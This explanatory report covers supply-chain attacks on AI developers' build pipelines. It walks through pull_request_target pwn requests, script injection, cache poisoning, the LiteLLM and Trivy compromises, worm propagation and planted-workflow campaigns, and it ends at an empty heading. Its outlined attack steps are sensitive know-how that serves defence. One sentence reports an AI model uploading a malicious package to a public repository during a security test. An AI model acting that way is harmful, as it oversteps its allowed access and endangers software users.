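# Supply-chain attacks on AI developers' build pipelines, including cache poisoning through untrusted pull requests

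## Build pipelines and the credentials they hold

In April 2026, OpenAI replaced the certificate that marks its Mac applications as genuine, because an automated job with access to it had downloaded and run a malicious version of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library (OpenAI, *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise*, 2026).

The job belonged to a build pipeline (also CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery), the automated system that tests, builds and publishes software whenever its code changes. An attack on a pipeline is a kind of software supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with something a product's makers rely on, such as a library, a tool or the machine that builds it, rather than breaking into the finished product. Pipelines are well suited to such attacks because they run large amounts of code that nobody at the company wrote and hold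 the credentials the company uses to publish its own.

### From a code change to a published package

A project's code is kept in a repository, which stores every earlier version of every file. GitHub hosts a large share of the world's repositories and runs its own pipeline service, GitHub Actions. *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most widely used pipeline service on GitHub. The terms below are GitHub's, but rival services such as CircleCI work in much the same way.

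Developers record each change as a commit. Each commit has a hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents that changes if they do. A branch is a sequence of commits. Projects normally build their releases from the default branch, usually called main, but many keep older release branches so that past versions can still receive fixes. Each branch has its own copy of the pipeline's instructions, and maintainers (the people with the right to change the project) often forget the copies on older branches. Ma and colleagues checked 474,490 release branches and found that 47% still had a weakness in their pipeline files that maintainers had already fixed on the default branch. Among branches that had the file, the share was 74%.

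Outsiders cannot write to the repository, so to contribute they make a fork, which is a personal copy, change the code there and open a pull request asking the maintainers to merge the change. Pipelines commonly test the proposed code before anyone has read it, so that maintainers do not spend time reviewing code that does not run.

Opening the pull request is an event, GitHub's term for any activity in a repository that starts the pipeline, such as a new commit or a new issue. The event triggers every workflow that lists it. A workflow is a file in the repository that specifies which jobs to run and on which event. Each job gets a runner, usually a virtual machine that GitHub creates for that job and then discards. A job consists of steps, and each step is either a command or an action, a ready-made component that often comes from somebody else's repository. All the steps of a job share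 one runner, so a test step can use the program that a build step has just produced, and a malicious step can read whatever the other steps leave on it.

The runner then fetches the repository's code, the actions and the dependencies, and carries out the steps (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026, *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows*). A workflow can point to an action by its commit hash, which always means the same code, or by a tag, as OpenAI's signing workflow did. A tag is a label that the action's owner can move to different code at any time.

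Dependencies are the outside code that a program needs. JavaScript projects download theirs mostly from a registry called npm, and Python projects mostly from PyPI. *PyPitfall* (2025) counted 627,810 projects on PyPI. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), 700 to 800 new projects arrive every day, and the registry works with outside researchers who scan them for malware. A project lists its direct dependencies by name, and these have dependencies of their own, and so on. The installer downloads all of them, including indirect (or transitive) dependencies that the project's developers may never have heard of.

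Without a lockfile, the installer takes the newest version of each package that meets the project's requirements. A lockfile records the exact version and hash of every package, so the next build either installs the same files or fails. PyPI does not consider a list of names and versions without hashes to be a lockfile, because only the hashes tie the list to particular files.

Many projects install whichever version of a package is newest. In March 2026 attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package for calling AI models, and users downloaded them 119,000 times in the two and a half hours before PyPI blocked them. That is about 780 downloads a minute, compared with around 1,700 normally, and PyPI concludes from this that 40 to 50% of installations were fetching the newest version. The estimate is rough because it relies on a weekly average. LiteLLM's *Security Update*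 (2026) gives a much shorter window of about 40 minutes. But at 1,700 downloads a minute, there would be only 68,000 downloads in that time even if every user took the malicious version, so PyPI's figure of two and a half hours seems closer to the truth.

Installing a package can run its code. An npm package may contain an install script, which npm ran automatically for years. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that npm 12, available from July 2026, no longer runs these scripts by default. The rest of the package's code still runs when the build or the tests load it.

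Once the dependencies are installed, the runner compiles or packages the program, often reusing files that earlier runs saved in a build cache. In a release workflow, the last steps sign the result and upload it to a registry or a download page. Other people's builds then install it as a dependency.

### What a runner holds

Publishing, signing and testing against live services require credentials, which the pipeline gives to the runner for the job. How much access the runner gets depends on the event that triggers the job. Under the ordinary pull_request event, a pull request from a fork runs with read-only rights and no secrets, as GitHub's *Compromised runners* explains. The similarly named pull_request_target trigger runs the workflow in the trusted context of the receiving repository. When the change comes from inside the project, the job may have access to everything described below.

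GitHub creates a repository token for each job before it starts and revokes the token when the job ends. The token gives access to only one repository, but an attacker who steals a token with write permission can change the code or replace the files in a release. The token's short life gives little protection because, according to GitHub, an attacker can automate the theft and complete it in a fraction of a second.

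Stored secrets, usually registry tokens, last longer. Maintainers enter them once in the repository's settings, and workflows read them by name. With LiteLLM's PyPI credentials, the attackers in March 2026 could publish packages without using its code or pipeline, and LiteLLM found signs that they had uploaded them straight to the registry. Such a token works until someone revokes it, so a thief can wait weeks before using it. GitHub masks the secrets it recognises in a job's logs, but GitHub warns in its documentation that masking is not a true security boundary, because code on the runner can disguise a secret or send it elsewhere.

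Some workflows also need access to other repositories. A deploy key gives access to only one, while an older "classic" personal access token gives access to every repository its owner can reach in every organisation they belong to. GitHub advises against ever putting a classic token in a workflow. A second intrusion at LiteLLM, in October 2026, illustrates how much a broad token can expose, although this token came from an internal tool for running AI agents, not from a runner. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the token gave the attacker control over all of LiteLLM's repositories. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen tokens both to push malicious packages and to approve them.

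Cloud keys let a workflow install software on machines that the company rents from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A thief with the keys can do whatever the account is allowed to do, which can include reading or deleting stored data, or starting more machines at the owner's expense. Users downloaded the malicious October release of LiteLLM about 49,000 times. Martin writes that within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins to see which of Amazon's AI models each account could use.

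A company can avoid storing cloud keys by using OIDC tokens, which take their name from the OpenID Connect standard. GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes the exchange:

1. The company tells its cloud provider which workflows to trust.
2. When a job runs, GitHub issues a signed token that states, among other things, the repository, the branch, the workflow and the event.
3. The job presents this token to the provider, which compares the statements with the company's rules.
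4. If they match, the provider returns an access token that is valid for that one job.

Registries accept the same kind of proof for publishing packages, a method they call trusted publishing. It leaves no password in the settings that an attacker could steal and use later. But any step in a job with the right permission can request the token, and the provider cannot distinguish a step the company wrote from code in a malicious package. An attacker who runs code in such a job therefore gets the same access as the job.

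Theft of a code-signing certificate directly puts the company's customers at risk. OpenAI acknowledged that a thief with its certificate could have signed their own program and made it look like legitimate OpenAI software. Apple also expects programs to have notarization, a record that Apple has checked them. The workflow that ran the malicious version of Axios had access to the notarization material too.

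Companies that build on AI models may also give their runners model API keys, which providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use to identify customers and bill them for use. Someone who steals a key can run models on the customer's account. Attackers now target AI credentials. The self-spreading malware Shai-Hulud searches 469 places for credentials, including the settings of AI tools, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026).

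In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, name three causes of the March attack on its build pipeline. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment. That environment stored, as static values, the publishing credentials for PyPI and for two stores of container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run). The pipeline also downloaded Trivy, a security scanner, without specifying a version, so a compromised Trivy ran with access to the credentials for all three publishing channels, which a scanner does not need. LiteLLM has since begun to run its tests, scans and releases in separate environments. It also removed about 6,000 open branches to leave attackers fewer places to work from.

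### Why AI developers are exposed

Little of this is specific to AI. OpenAI had to replace certificates again in May, and wrote in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that attackers increasingly target shared dependencies and development tools rather than any single company. Still, several practices in AI development increase the attack surface.

AI software depends on many packages. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) assembled a stack of 48 open-source projects that cover the work of an AI system, from collecting data to serving a model. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and the total rises to 11,508 packages when indirect dependencies are included. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and their dependencies another 309 million, so developers who choose these projects also take on nearly four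 lines of code they didn't select for every line they did. No company runs exactly this stack, and the count omits the indirect dependencies of C and C++ components, so the figures only indicate scale.

Cesarano and Monperrus did not measure ordinary software for comparison, but long dependency chains are common in software generally. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) cites Arafat (2025), who found that a declared dependency brought in a median of eight to ten indirect ones across ten package ecosystems. AI developers are probably exposed more by the number of components they combine than by anything unusual about those components. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) lists 388 Python packages from outside the standard library in open-source language-model projects.

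AI companies also publish SDKs (software development kits, the libraries customers use to call their models) and many coding tools as open source, and a public repository normally accepts pull requests from anyone. Fares and colleagues collected 2,722 workflows for their study of security scanners from 388 open-source repositories of companies such as Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA. An attacker can read the same files to learn which events start a workflow and which secrets it uses.

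Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool, went from version 0.119.0 in the company's notice of 10 April 2026 to version 0.130.0 in its notice of 13 May, an average of one version number every three days. A team that releases this often is unlikely to have a person unlock the signing key each time, so the key tends to stay where the automation can use it. Each build is also another opportunity to install whatever package versions are in the registries that day.

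Gateway packages may be the most rewarding target. A gateway such as LiteLLM connects an application to many model providers, so a developer can switch providers without rewriting the program. To do this, it needs a key for each provider. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, says that LiteLLM has over 95 million downloads a month and that the March attacker compromised one package and "got the keys to everything". The malware also searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and keys to remote servers.

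Some of those at risk had never chosen LiteLLM, which warned that agent frameworks and MCP servers (programs that connect a model to outside tools) could have installed it as an indirect dependency. Users of its official container image were not affected, because that image pins its dependencies to specific versions. By August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) had reported possible exposure at more than 2,500 organisations and in hundreds of thousands of pipelines. Those figures count where credentials may have leaked, and the number of actual thefts may be smaller.

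### Two routes to the runner

PyPI distinguishes two ways in which malware gets into packages that people already use. Attackers may go after a project whose repository, release workflow or login is insecure. Or they may go after developers who install the newest version of a dependency, and steal publishing tokens from their machines. In a build pipeline, the corresponding routes are an untrusted contribution, which a workflow runs with more trust than it deserves, and a malicious dependency, which the build installs. GitHub narrowed the contribution route in 2026. InfoQ (2026) reports that the standard action for fetching code no longer fetches a fork's code under commonly exploited triggers unless a team explicitly allows it, and that runs from untrusted triggers can now only read the cache. Where either route remains open, it ends at a runner that holds credentials:

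```
MALICIOUS DEPENDENCY            UNTRUSTED CONTRIBUTION

package on a registry           pull request from a fork
          |                                |
          v                                v
a build installs it             a trusted workflow runs it,
          |                     or the build cache carries it
          |                                |
          +--------------+-----------------+
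                         |
                         v
             a runner with credentials
                         |
                         v
          an altered release on a registry
                         |
                         v
           builds that install the release
```

The bottom of the diagram leads back to the top left because the altered release is a malicious dependency for every project that installs it. PyPI expects the cycle to continue as long as it yields new credentials.

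## How a malicious package enters a build and spreads

PyPI and npm accept a new version of a package from anyone who presents a valid publishing credential for it. Neither registry compares the files with the code in the project's repository, so a thief with the credential can publish anything under the project's name. Most malware on PyPI arrives in newly created packages, which attackers must persuade people to install, often by imitating a popular name, whereas a hijacked package already has users. In March 2026, attackers hijacked LiteLLM and Telnyx (a library for telephone services), which Datadog Security Labs described as "not fake or typo-squatted packages", and users' builds installed the malicious versions as a routine update.

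### From a new version to stolen credentials

The attacker first needs builds to select the new version. Many do so automatically, because the project accepts a range of versions, such as "1.80 or later", and has no lockfile. The last clean version of LiteLLM before the March attack was 1.82.6, and the attackers numbered theirs 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Willison (2026) reports an analysis by Daniel Hnyk, who found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which specified version ranges that allowed the malicious releases. Libraries normally use ranges, because two libraries that required different exact versions of the same dependency could not work in the same program. Whoever builds the final application therefore has to fix the versions with a lockfile.

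Something must then trigger the malicious code. An npm package can use an install script. Python's usual package format, the wheel, has no install scripts, but the two malicious versions of LiteLLM used other triggers. According to LiteLLM, the code in version 1.82.7 was in the gateway server's file, so it ran when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 also contained a .pth file, which Python reads every time it starts. A machine with 1.82.8 installed would therefore run the malware the next time any Python program started, even if nobody there ever used LiteLLM. In a build pipeline, that may happen within seconds.

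Once it runs, the malware searches for credentials where build tools keep them. The malware in Trivy, the scanner the attackers used to reach LiteLLM, took SSH keys (which open remote servers), cloud credentials and environment variables. Environment variables are named settings through which a pipeline usually passes secrets to its steps. According to GitLab's advisory, the malware also read the memory of running programs, where secrets must be readable for the programs to use them.

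The malware encrypted the data it found and sent it to a web address that matched that of Aqua Security, the maker of Trivy, except for two swapped letters. If that failed, it used a stolen GitHub token to create a repository in the victim's account and uploaded the data there. A company can block an unknown address fairly easily, but most developers need access to GitHub.

If the haul includes a publishing token, the attacker can release a malicious version of another package, and the route begins again.

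### Why the source code shows nothing

Developers who search their own repository for the cause will usually find nothing, because their dependency list still contains the same package name and version range. Only the files that the registry delivers have changed, and without a lockfile the repository has no record of them.

The maintainers' repository can look just as clean. In March the attackers uploaded their packages straight to PyPI, and LiteLLM confirmed that no malicious code had reached its main branch. People who had installed LiteLLM from source on GitHub were safe. Code review could not have caught the attack, because reviewers look at changes to the repository and the attackers made none. To find out which older releases users could trust, LiteLLM had to compare each published package with the commit it was supposed to come from.

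### Ways in

A stolen account or publishing token lets an attacker upload a release from any computer. Some projects normally publish through their pipeline with a provenance attestation, a signed record of the workflow and commit that produced the package. PyPI points out that users of these projects can notice a release that did not come through the usual workflow. LiteLLM and Telnyx adopted trusted publishing, which provides such records, only after the attacks.

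An attacker who controls the release pipeline can publish a malicious package with the same signatures as a genuine one. This happened to LiteLLM in October.

A third method is to move the tag that workflows use to refer to a reusable GitHub action, which doesn't require publishing a new version. In March 2025 attackers did this to tj-actions/changed-files, an action that more than 23,000 repositories used to list the files affected by a change. They pointed its existing version tags at a malicious commit that read secrets from the runner's memory and printed them in the workflow's log, which anyone could read if the repository was public. Even workflows that had stayed on an old version for safety received the malicious code, unless they referred to the action by its commit hash.

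Attackers can also exploit how an installer chooses between sources, a technique called dependency confusion that doesn't require breaking into anything. In December 2022, nightly test builds of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, depended on a package called torchtriton, hosted on PyTorch's own server. Someone else registered the same name on PyPI. The installer gave PyPI priority, so people who installed a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December received that person's package, which copied files such as SSH keys from their home directories. PyTorch then renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI. Any company whose internal packages have names nobody has registered publicly is exposed to the same attack.

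AI models can also upload malicious packages. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded one to a public software repository during a security test that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM, March 2026

Trivy is an open-source scanner for known software vulnerabilities. Pipelines run it automatically, sometimes in the same environment as their release steps, which made it a good starting point for attacks by a group called TeamPCP.

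In late February 2026, the attackers exploited a misconfigured pull_request_target workflow in Trivy's repository and stole a personal access token (Akamai, 2026). The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but Aqua Security later found that some of the old ones still worked. According to Mondoo's vulnerability database entry, *CVE-2026-33634*, the team took a few days to revoke all the old credentials, and the attackers could have used a token that was still valid to read the new secrets during that time. In *20 Days Later* (2026), written during the investigation, BoostSecurity suspected instead that nobody had ever replaced the stolen token. Under either explanation, the attackers still had access 18 days after the disclosure.

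On 19 March at about 17:43 UTC, the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, the GitHub action that runs the Trivy scanner, and all seven tags of setup-trivy, which installs it. About forty minutes later, they published a malicious version of Trivy itself. That version stayed up for about three hours and the moved trivy-action tags for about twelve, according to Wiz's *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23*. On 22 March, they put two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a public store of container images.

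Dholakia and Jaff write that LiteLLM's pipeline ran entirely on CircleCI at the time and used the latest version of Trivy. GitHub actions run on GitHub's service, so LiteLLM presumably picked up a malicious copy of the scanner rather than one of the moved tags. The attackers used the stolen PyPI credentials to publish the first malicious version of LiteLLM on 24 March at 10:39 UTC. Datadog Security Labs reports that the campaign had by then also passed through npm, Aqua's internal repositories and Checkmarx, another security company. The campaign reached Telnyx on 27 March.

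The malicious LiteLLM versions collected environment variables, SSH keys, database passwords, cloud credentials and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. They also spread to Kubernetes clusters, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), so one infected machine could endanger a company's whole fleet. FutureSearch, an AI research company, was the first to report the malware to PyPI. Hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion of the malware on GitHub, and the owner's account closed the discussion as "not planned". FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very likely controlled that account too.

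PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and blocked the packages 1 hour and 12 minutes later. According to LiteLLM's account, the packages had already disappeared before that first report. Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads covers only 46 minutes, so it does not contradict PyPI's higher total. In the Telnyx case, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic block, but it came 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload, and more than half of that time passed after the first report.

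Ofonagoro's August figure of more than 2,500 exposed organisations may include companies whose builds installed one of the two versions but where the malware found no working key. The accompanying figure of hundreds of thousands of pipelines is harder to interpret. G DATA's *LiteLLM in the crosshairs* (2026) likewise says that hundreds of thousands of systems may have downloaded the packages, but PyPI counted only about 119,000 downloads, and a busy pipeline can account for several. Companies that keep an internal copy of PyPI can install a package many times from one download, which may explain part of the difference. The larger figures may also include pipelines that only shared credentials with an infected one.

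### LiteLLM again, October 2026

The March attackers had stolen a publishing token and gone around LiteLLM's pipeline. In October an attacker took over the pipeline itself.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to the master key of an internal platform for AI agents. LiteLLM had accidentally published the key in May and failed to revoke it. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the platform and copy a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The platform's agents needed a token to open pull requests, but this one could do anything the owner could and was exempt from the second login check that GitHub normally requires before sensitive changes.

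The attacker then stole credentials that would attract less attention. That evening they committed new workflows to throwaway branches of two repositories. A workflow on a branch can run as soon as someone commits it, without a review or a merge. These workflows sent the pipeline's secrets, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights, to an outside address. The attacker deleted both runs within minutes, and the theft was discovered only after the malicious release eleven days later. Before the discovery, the attacker had also searched other internal systems, mainly for keys to AI models. Zanki published the discovery on 23 October in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran* (2026).

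On 21 October the attacker tried to change LiteLLM's release tool so that it would fetch the source code from "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm". Very few people could approve changes to the tool, and the proposal failed. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off that restriction and pushed the change through.

The last remaining check was release approval. Normally an engineer starts a release and a special account, locked to a device in LiteLLM's office, approves it. A few days earlier, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to get bug fixes out faster, so that one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker had two stolen identities and so could do both. Wang concedes that the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, and believes the attacker used separate accounts to avoid drawing attention in the logs.

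The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the times of the main events:

| 21 October (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides the protections and redirects the release pipeline |
| 11:39 | LiteLLM 1.107.0 appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious container images appear |
| 11:53 | The attacker starts deleting the records of the release runs |
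| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| 13:23 | PyPI blocks the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM has removed or replaced the images |

PyPI responded faster than in March, taking 1 hour and 44 minutes. There were about 49,000 downloads in that time, or about 470 a minute, compared with 780 a minute in March. Perhaps fewer users now install new versions automatically, but the comparison is rough because the number of installations varies with the time of day.

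The images stayed up longer because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could log in to the image store. The official image had been safe in the March attack, but Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that this time the tags "latest" and "main-stable" both led to malicious images. LiteLLM had begun signing its images after March so that users could check where they came from. Its pipeline built and signed the malicious release too, so a valid signature showed only where an image came from, not that it was safe.

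The package contained a credential stealer and a backdoor that let the attacker return. Singh (2026) found in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that both ran every time Python started. The malware took cloud credentials, SSH keys, passwords saved in browsers, and tokens for AI coding tools. It also read the AI providers' keys from the gateway's database.

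### Shai-Hulud and other worms

TeamPCP used the credentials from one project to attack the next. A worm automates that step. Shai-Hulud, which takes its name from the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*, appeared on npm in September 2025. The US cybersecurity agency CISA described its method in an alert that month. In outline, it spreads as follows:

1. A developer or a build installs an infected package, and its install script starts the malware.
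2. The malware searches the machine for credentials, including npm publishing tokens.
3. It uses a token to log in to npm as the developer and adds its own code to other packages which that developer maintains.
4. It publishes them as new versions, and the next victims install them.

The worm spreads without further action by the attacker. How far it spreads depends largely on whose machines it infects. It can steal from a machine that has no publishing token, but it cannot publish packages from there. If it reaches a maintainer with fifty packages, it can infect all fifty within minutes. Build pipelines are especially likely to spread it because they install packages all day and some hold publishing rights. CISA counted more than 500 infected packages in the first wave.

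A later version, Mini Shai-Hulud, struck on 11 May 2026. It compromised more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, according to LiteLLM, which checked whether the attack affected its own users. The victims included TanStack, which makes popular JavaScript libraries. The attackers reached its releases through a poisoned build cache. One of the two PyPI packages was mistralai, which Python programs use to access models from the French AI company Mistral. Its malware ran when a program imported the package, so blocking install scripts would not have stopped it. LiteLLM was not affected because it calls Mistral's models over the web without using that package.

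Other trackers can report quite different totals for the same attack and all be correct. Some count packages and others count malicious versions, and one package can have several. The March attack on LiteLLM, for example, counts as one package or two versions. Trackers also cover different registries. A count made in the first hours misses anything the worm publishes later, and a later count can miss versions that the registry has already deleted. The figure of 170 is a count of packages, and the number of machines that installed them could be far higher or, for obscure packages, close to zero.

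### Planted workflows, November 2026

An attacker with a stolen GitHub token can reach a pipeline's secrets without a package by adding a workflow to a repository and letting it run, as happened in the October attack on LiteLLM. Several campaigns did this in bulk in the autumn of 2026.

The largest began on 10 November. The security company Aikido named it wfx-loot, after the attacker's own labels for the malware and the stolen data. StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* found that the attacker exploited no flaw in GitHub and simply used valid tokens of real developers and automated accounts. For each repository that a token could write to, the attack went through the same stages:

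1. The attacker opened a harmless-looking pull request about documentation, to test whether the token worked.
2. Where the token's permissions and the repository's setup allowed it, they added a script of about 1,500 lines to an existing workflow, to the installation of npm packages or to a new workflow on a temporary branch.
3. The script collected the pipeline's secrets, cloud credentials and tokens for AI tools, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic.
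4. Usually within a minute, the attacker reversed the change and deleted the record of the run.

Often the only remaining trace was a missing number in the repository's list of runs. Some copies of the script were in ordinary files that the pipeline already ran, so searching only the workflow files would miss them.

Zorz (2026), in *Check your GitHub repos*, reports Aikido's count of 61,764 repositories that received the test pull request and 4,837 compromised accounts. Headlines about tens of thousands of affected repositories refer to those that received this test. StepSecurity estimates that the script itself went to thousands of repositories, and Aikido confirmed that it ran in more than 1,800, about 3% of those tested. The true number of repositories where it ran is probably higher, because the attacker deleted the evidence and outside researchers cannot see private repositories. About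 one in six test requests went to repositories that the account's holder did not own, so a project can lose its secrets through a collaborator's stolen token even if its owner has done everything right.

There is similar confusion about the size of an earlier campaign. *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (Poireault, 2026) covers an October wave of GhostAction, an operation first seen in 2025. Despite its title, the article reports that the two hijacked accounts behind the wave had planted workflows in hundreds of repositories. The researchers' own report, Socket's *New GhostAction Wave Hits Hundreds of Repos* (2026), also puts the number in the hundreds, so the lower figure is more credible. Aikido thinks that different attackers ran GhostAction and wfx-loot, although wfx-loot hit many of the same accounts and its script ended up inside GhostAction's leftover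 workflow in more than 100 repositories.

*Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a third campaign of this kind, which planted more than 13,500 branches through over 850 compromised accounts, starting in September. A new GitHub control blocked the campaign in public repositories, but the campaign still succeeded in private ones, where companies are more likely to keep valuable secrets.

The November campaign also reached package registries, apparently by accident. Some projects automatically publish a new version whenever their code changes, and at least two did so before the attacker reversed the malicious change. One was a package on Packagist, the PHP package registry, and Aikido advises treating any machine that installed or opened it as compromised. The other was a Go module, where the script was in a workflow file that Go never runs. Aikido believes the attacker was mainly after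 pipeline secrets, but at least 50 of the compromised users appear to publish packages.

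## How a stranger's pull request comes to run with a project's trust

The attackers in the wfx-loot campaign needed stolen tokens to run code in other people's pipelines. An outsider with no credentials can sometimes do the same by opening a pull request, because many projects automatically build and test code that strangers submit. The danger depends largely on which of two similarly named triggers the workflow uses.

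### pull_request and pull_request_target

Both triggers start a workflow when someone opens or updates a pull request. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains how they differ, as does RunsOn's *pull_request vs pull_request_target in GitHub Actions*, a guide from a company that sells runners. For a pull request from a fork, the main differences are:

| | pull_request | pull_request_target |
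|---|---|---|
| Workflow file | The outsider's version | The project's version, from the default branch |
| Code on the runner by default | The project with the outsider's change merged in | The default branch without the change |
| Repository token | Read-only | Read and write, unless the project restricts it |
| Secrets | None | Those of the repository and its organisation |
| Build cache | Writes go to a cache for this pull request only | Shares the default branch's cache, with read-only access since June 2026 |
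| Maintainer's approval | Needed by default for a first-time contributor | Not needed |

Under pull_request, the outsider can change any of the code that runs, including the workflow file, so GitHub gives the run no credentials worth stealing. By default, pull_request_target runs only the project's own code, so GitHub gives it the project's credentials. Both defaults are safe, but a pull_request_target workflow that runs the outsider's code puts those credentials at risk.

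The damage the token can do often depends on the project's age. According to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), workflows in projects from before February 2023 can write to everything in the repository unless someone has restricted them. Newer projects start with read-only tokens.

Projects have good reasons to use pull_request_target. GitHub Security Lab's *Preventing pwn requests* explains that GitHub introduced it so that workflows could label pull requests and comment on them, which a read-only token doesn't allow. A busy project may want to label documentation changes, assign reviewers or close spam, and none of these tasks involves running the proposed code.

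Some tests are harder to run safely because they download packages from a private registry or use a cloud account, so they need a secret and the outsider's code at the same time. If a maintainer switches such tests to pull_request_target, they no longer test the change, because the runner fetches the default branch. GitHub Security Lab has seen projects with workflows in this state and describes them as broken but not vulnerable. The obvious fix, adding a line that fetches the pull request's code, makes the workflow vulnerable. Fiedler and Larson (2026), in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, write that the maintainers of the projects attacked in this way "weren't careless", since the safe and unsafe versions look alike. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced a stricter default for public repositories, where the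 trigger now works only if the owners allow it.

### The pwn request

An attack on such a workflow goes through these steps:

1. The attacker searches public repositories for a workflow that uses pull_request_target and fetches the pull request's code.
2. They fork the repository and change a file that the workflow will run, such as a build script or a test. They can also add a dependency with a malicious install script.
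3. They open a pull request, and GitHub starts the workflow without waiting for anyone's approval.
4. The workflow fetches the attacker's files onto the runner. At this point they are still harmless, because nothing has executed them.
5. The next step builds or tests the project and so runs the attacker's code, which can now use the job's token and secrets.

The maintainers can still reject the pull request, but by then the attacker has stolen the credentials. The s1ngularity attack on Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, began with a pwn request, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The Case For Github Actions Security After Recent Supply Chain Attacks* (2026).

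A workflow is safe if it stops after the fourth step, for example if it only searches the outsider's files for a word or lists their differences from the default branch. But a workflow can easily run the outsider's code by accident, because configuration files can also contain code. Trivy's workflow was meant to check a pull request for changes to the program's interface. The attacker altered a small action, stored in Trivy's own repository, that installed the Go programming language before the check. Wiz's *Primer on GitHub Actions Security* says that the people who wrote the workflow believed it was secure. *GitHub Actions is a trap* (2026) points out that the workflow matched an example GitHub had warned about in 2021.

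Until December 2025, an attacker could get around a workflow fix on the default branch by aiming the pull request at an old branch that lacked the fix, because GitHub would use that branch's copy of the workflow. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* acknowledges that attackers had used this to exploit weaknesses that maintainers thought they had fixed.

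Other triggers allow the same attack. Some projects run their tests when someone comments a command such as "/test". Anyone can comment on a public pull request, so if the workflow does not check who wrote the comment, an outsider can submit malicious code and then trigger it with a comment.

### Text that becomes a command

Sometimes an attacker does not need the workflow to run any code from the pull request. Workflows often use text the outsider chose, such as a title or branch name, to write a message or to send formatting corrections back to the right branch. If the workflow places this text directly in a command, GitHub inserts it before the shell, the program that interprets commands, reads the line. The shell cannot distinguish the outsider's text from the maintainer's, so it will run shell commands contained in a branch name, an attack known as script injection.

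Fiedler and Larson describe an April 2026 attack on elementary-data, a Python package. One of its workflows put comment text straight into a shell script. An attacker wrote a comment on a pull request, and the commands in it ran with a token that could write to the repository. The attacker used the token to add a malicious file and create a release tag. The project's own release pipeline then published the result on PyPI. Reviewing the pull request's code would not have helped, because the attack was in the comment.

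### A trusted workflow that relies on an untrusted one

GitHub recommends splitting the work into two workflows when a project needs to run an outsider's code and also write to the repository. The first, started by the pull_request trigger, tests the code without access to secrets and saves the results in a file called an artifact. When it finishes, the workflow_run trigger starts the second workflow from the default branch, with access to secrets. The second workflow reads the results and posts them as a comment.

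The outsider's code produced the artifact, so the outsider controls its contents. The second workflow can safely read a test score from it, but running a program from it would give the outsider's code the second workflow's credentials. Even simple values need checking. For example, the first workflow usually has to record the pull request's number, because GitHub does not pass it on for forks, and the outsider could replace that number. RunsOn's sample workflow therefore rejects anything but digits.

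An attack on Azure Karpenter Provider, Microsoft's tool for adding machines to Kubernetes clusters, exploited a chain of this kind in August 2024. According to Fares and colleagues, the chain passed a reference to code in an outsider's fork to a privileged workflow, which fetched and ran the code. The attack exposed the pipeline's credentials.

### Why a job without secrets seemed safe

Some maintainers knew that their workflow ran outsiders' code under `pull_request_target` but thought there was nothing to steal. If the workflow references no secrets and its token can only read a public repository, an attacker seems to gain only a few minutes' use of a machine that GitHub will soon delete.

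Many of these jobs had more access than their maintainers realised. GitHub Security Lab warns that even a workflow that doesn't reference any secrets still has the repository token, which has write access unless the project restricts it. Any program on the runner may be able to read the token from memory. The standard action for fetching code also saves it to disk by default.

Restricting the token to read-only access solves that problem, but a job that cannot change the repository can still affect later jobs. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that every workflow run used to receive a separate token for writing to the build cache, so an outsider's code could leave altered files there for a trusted run to execute.

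### PyTorch's self-hosted runners

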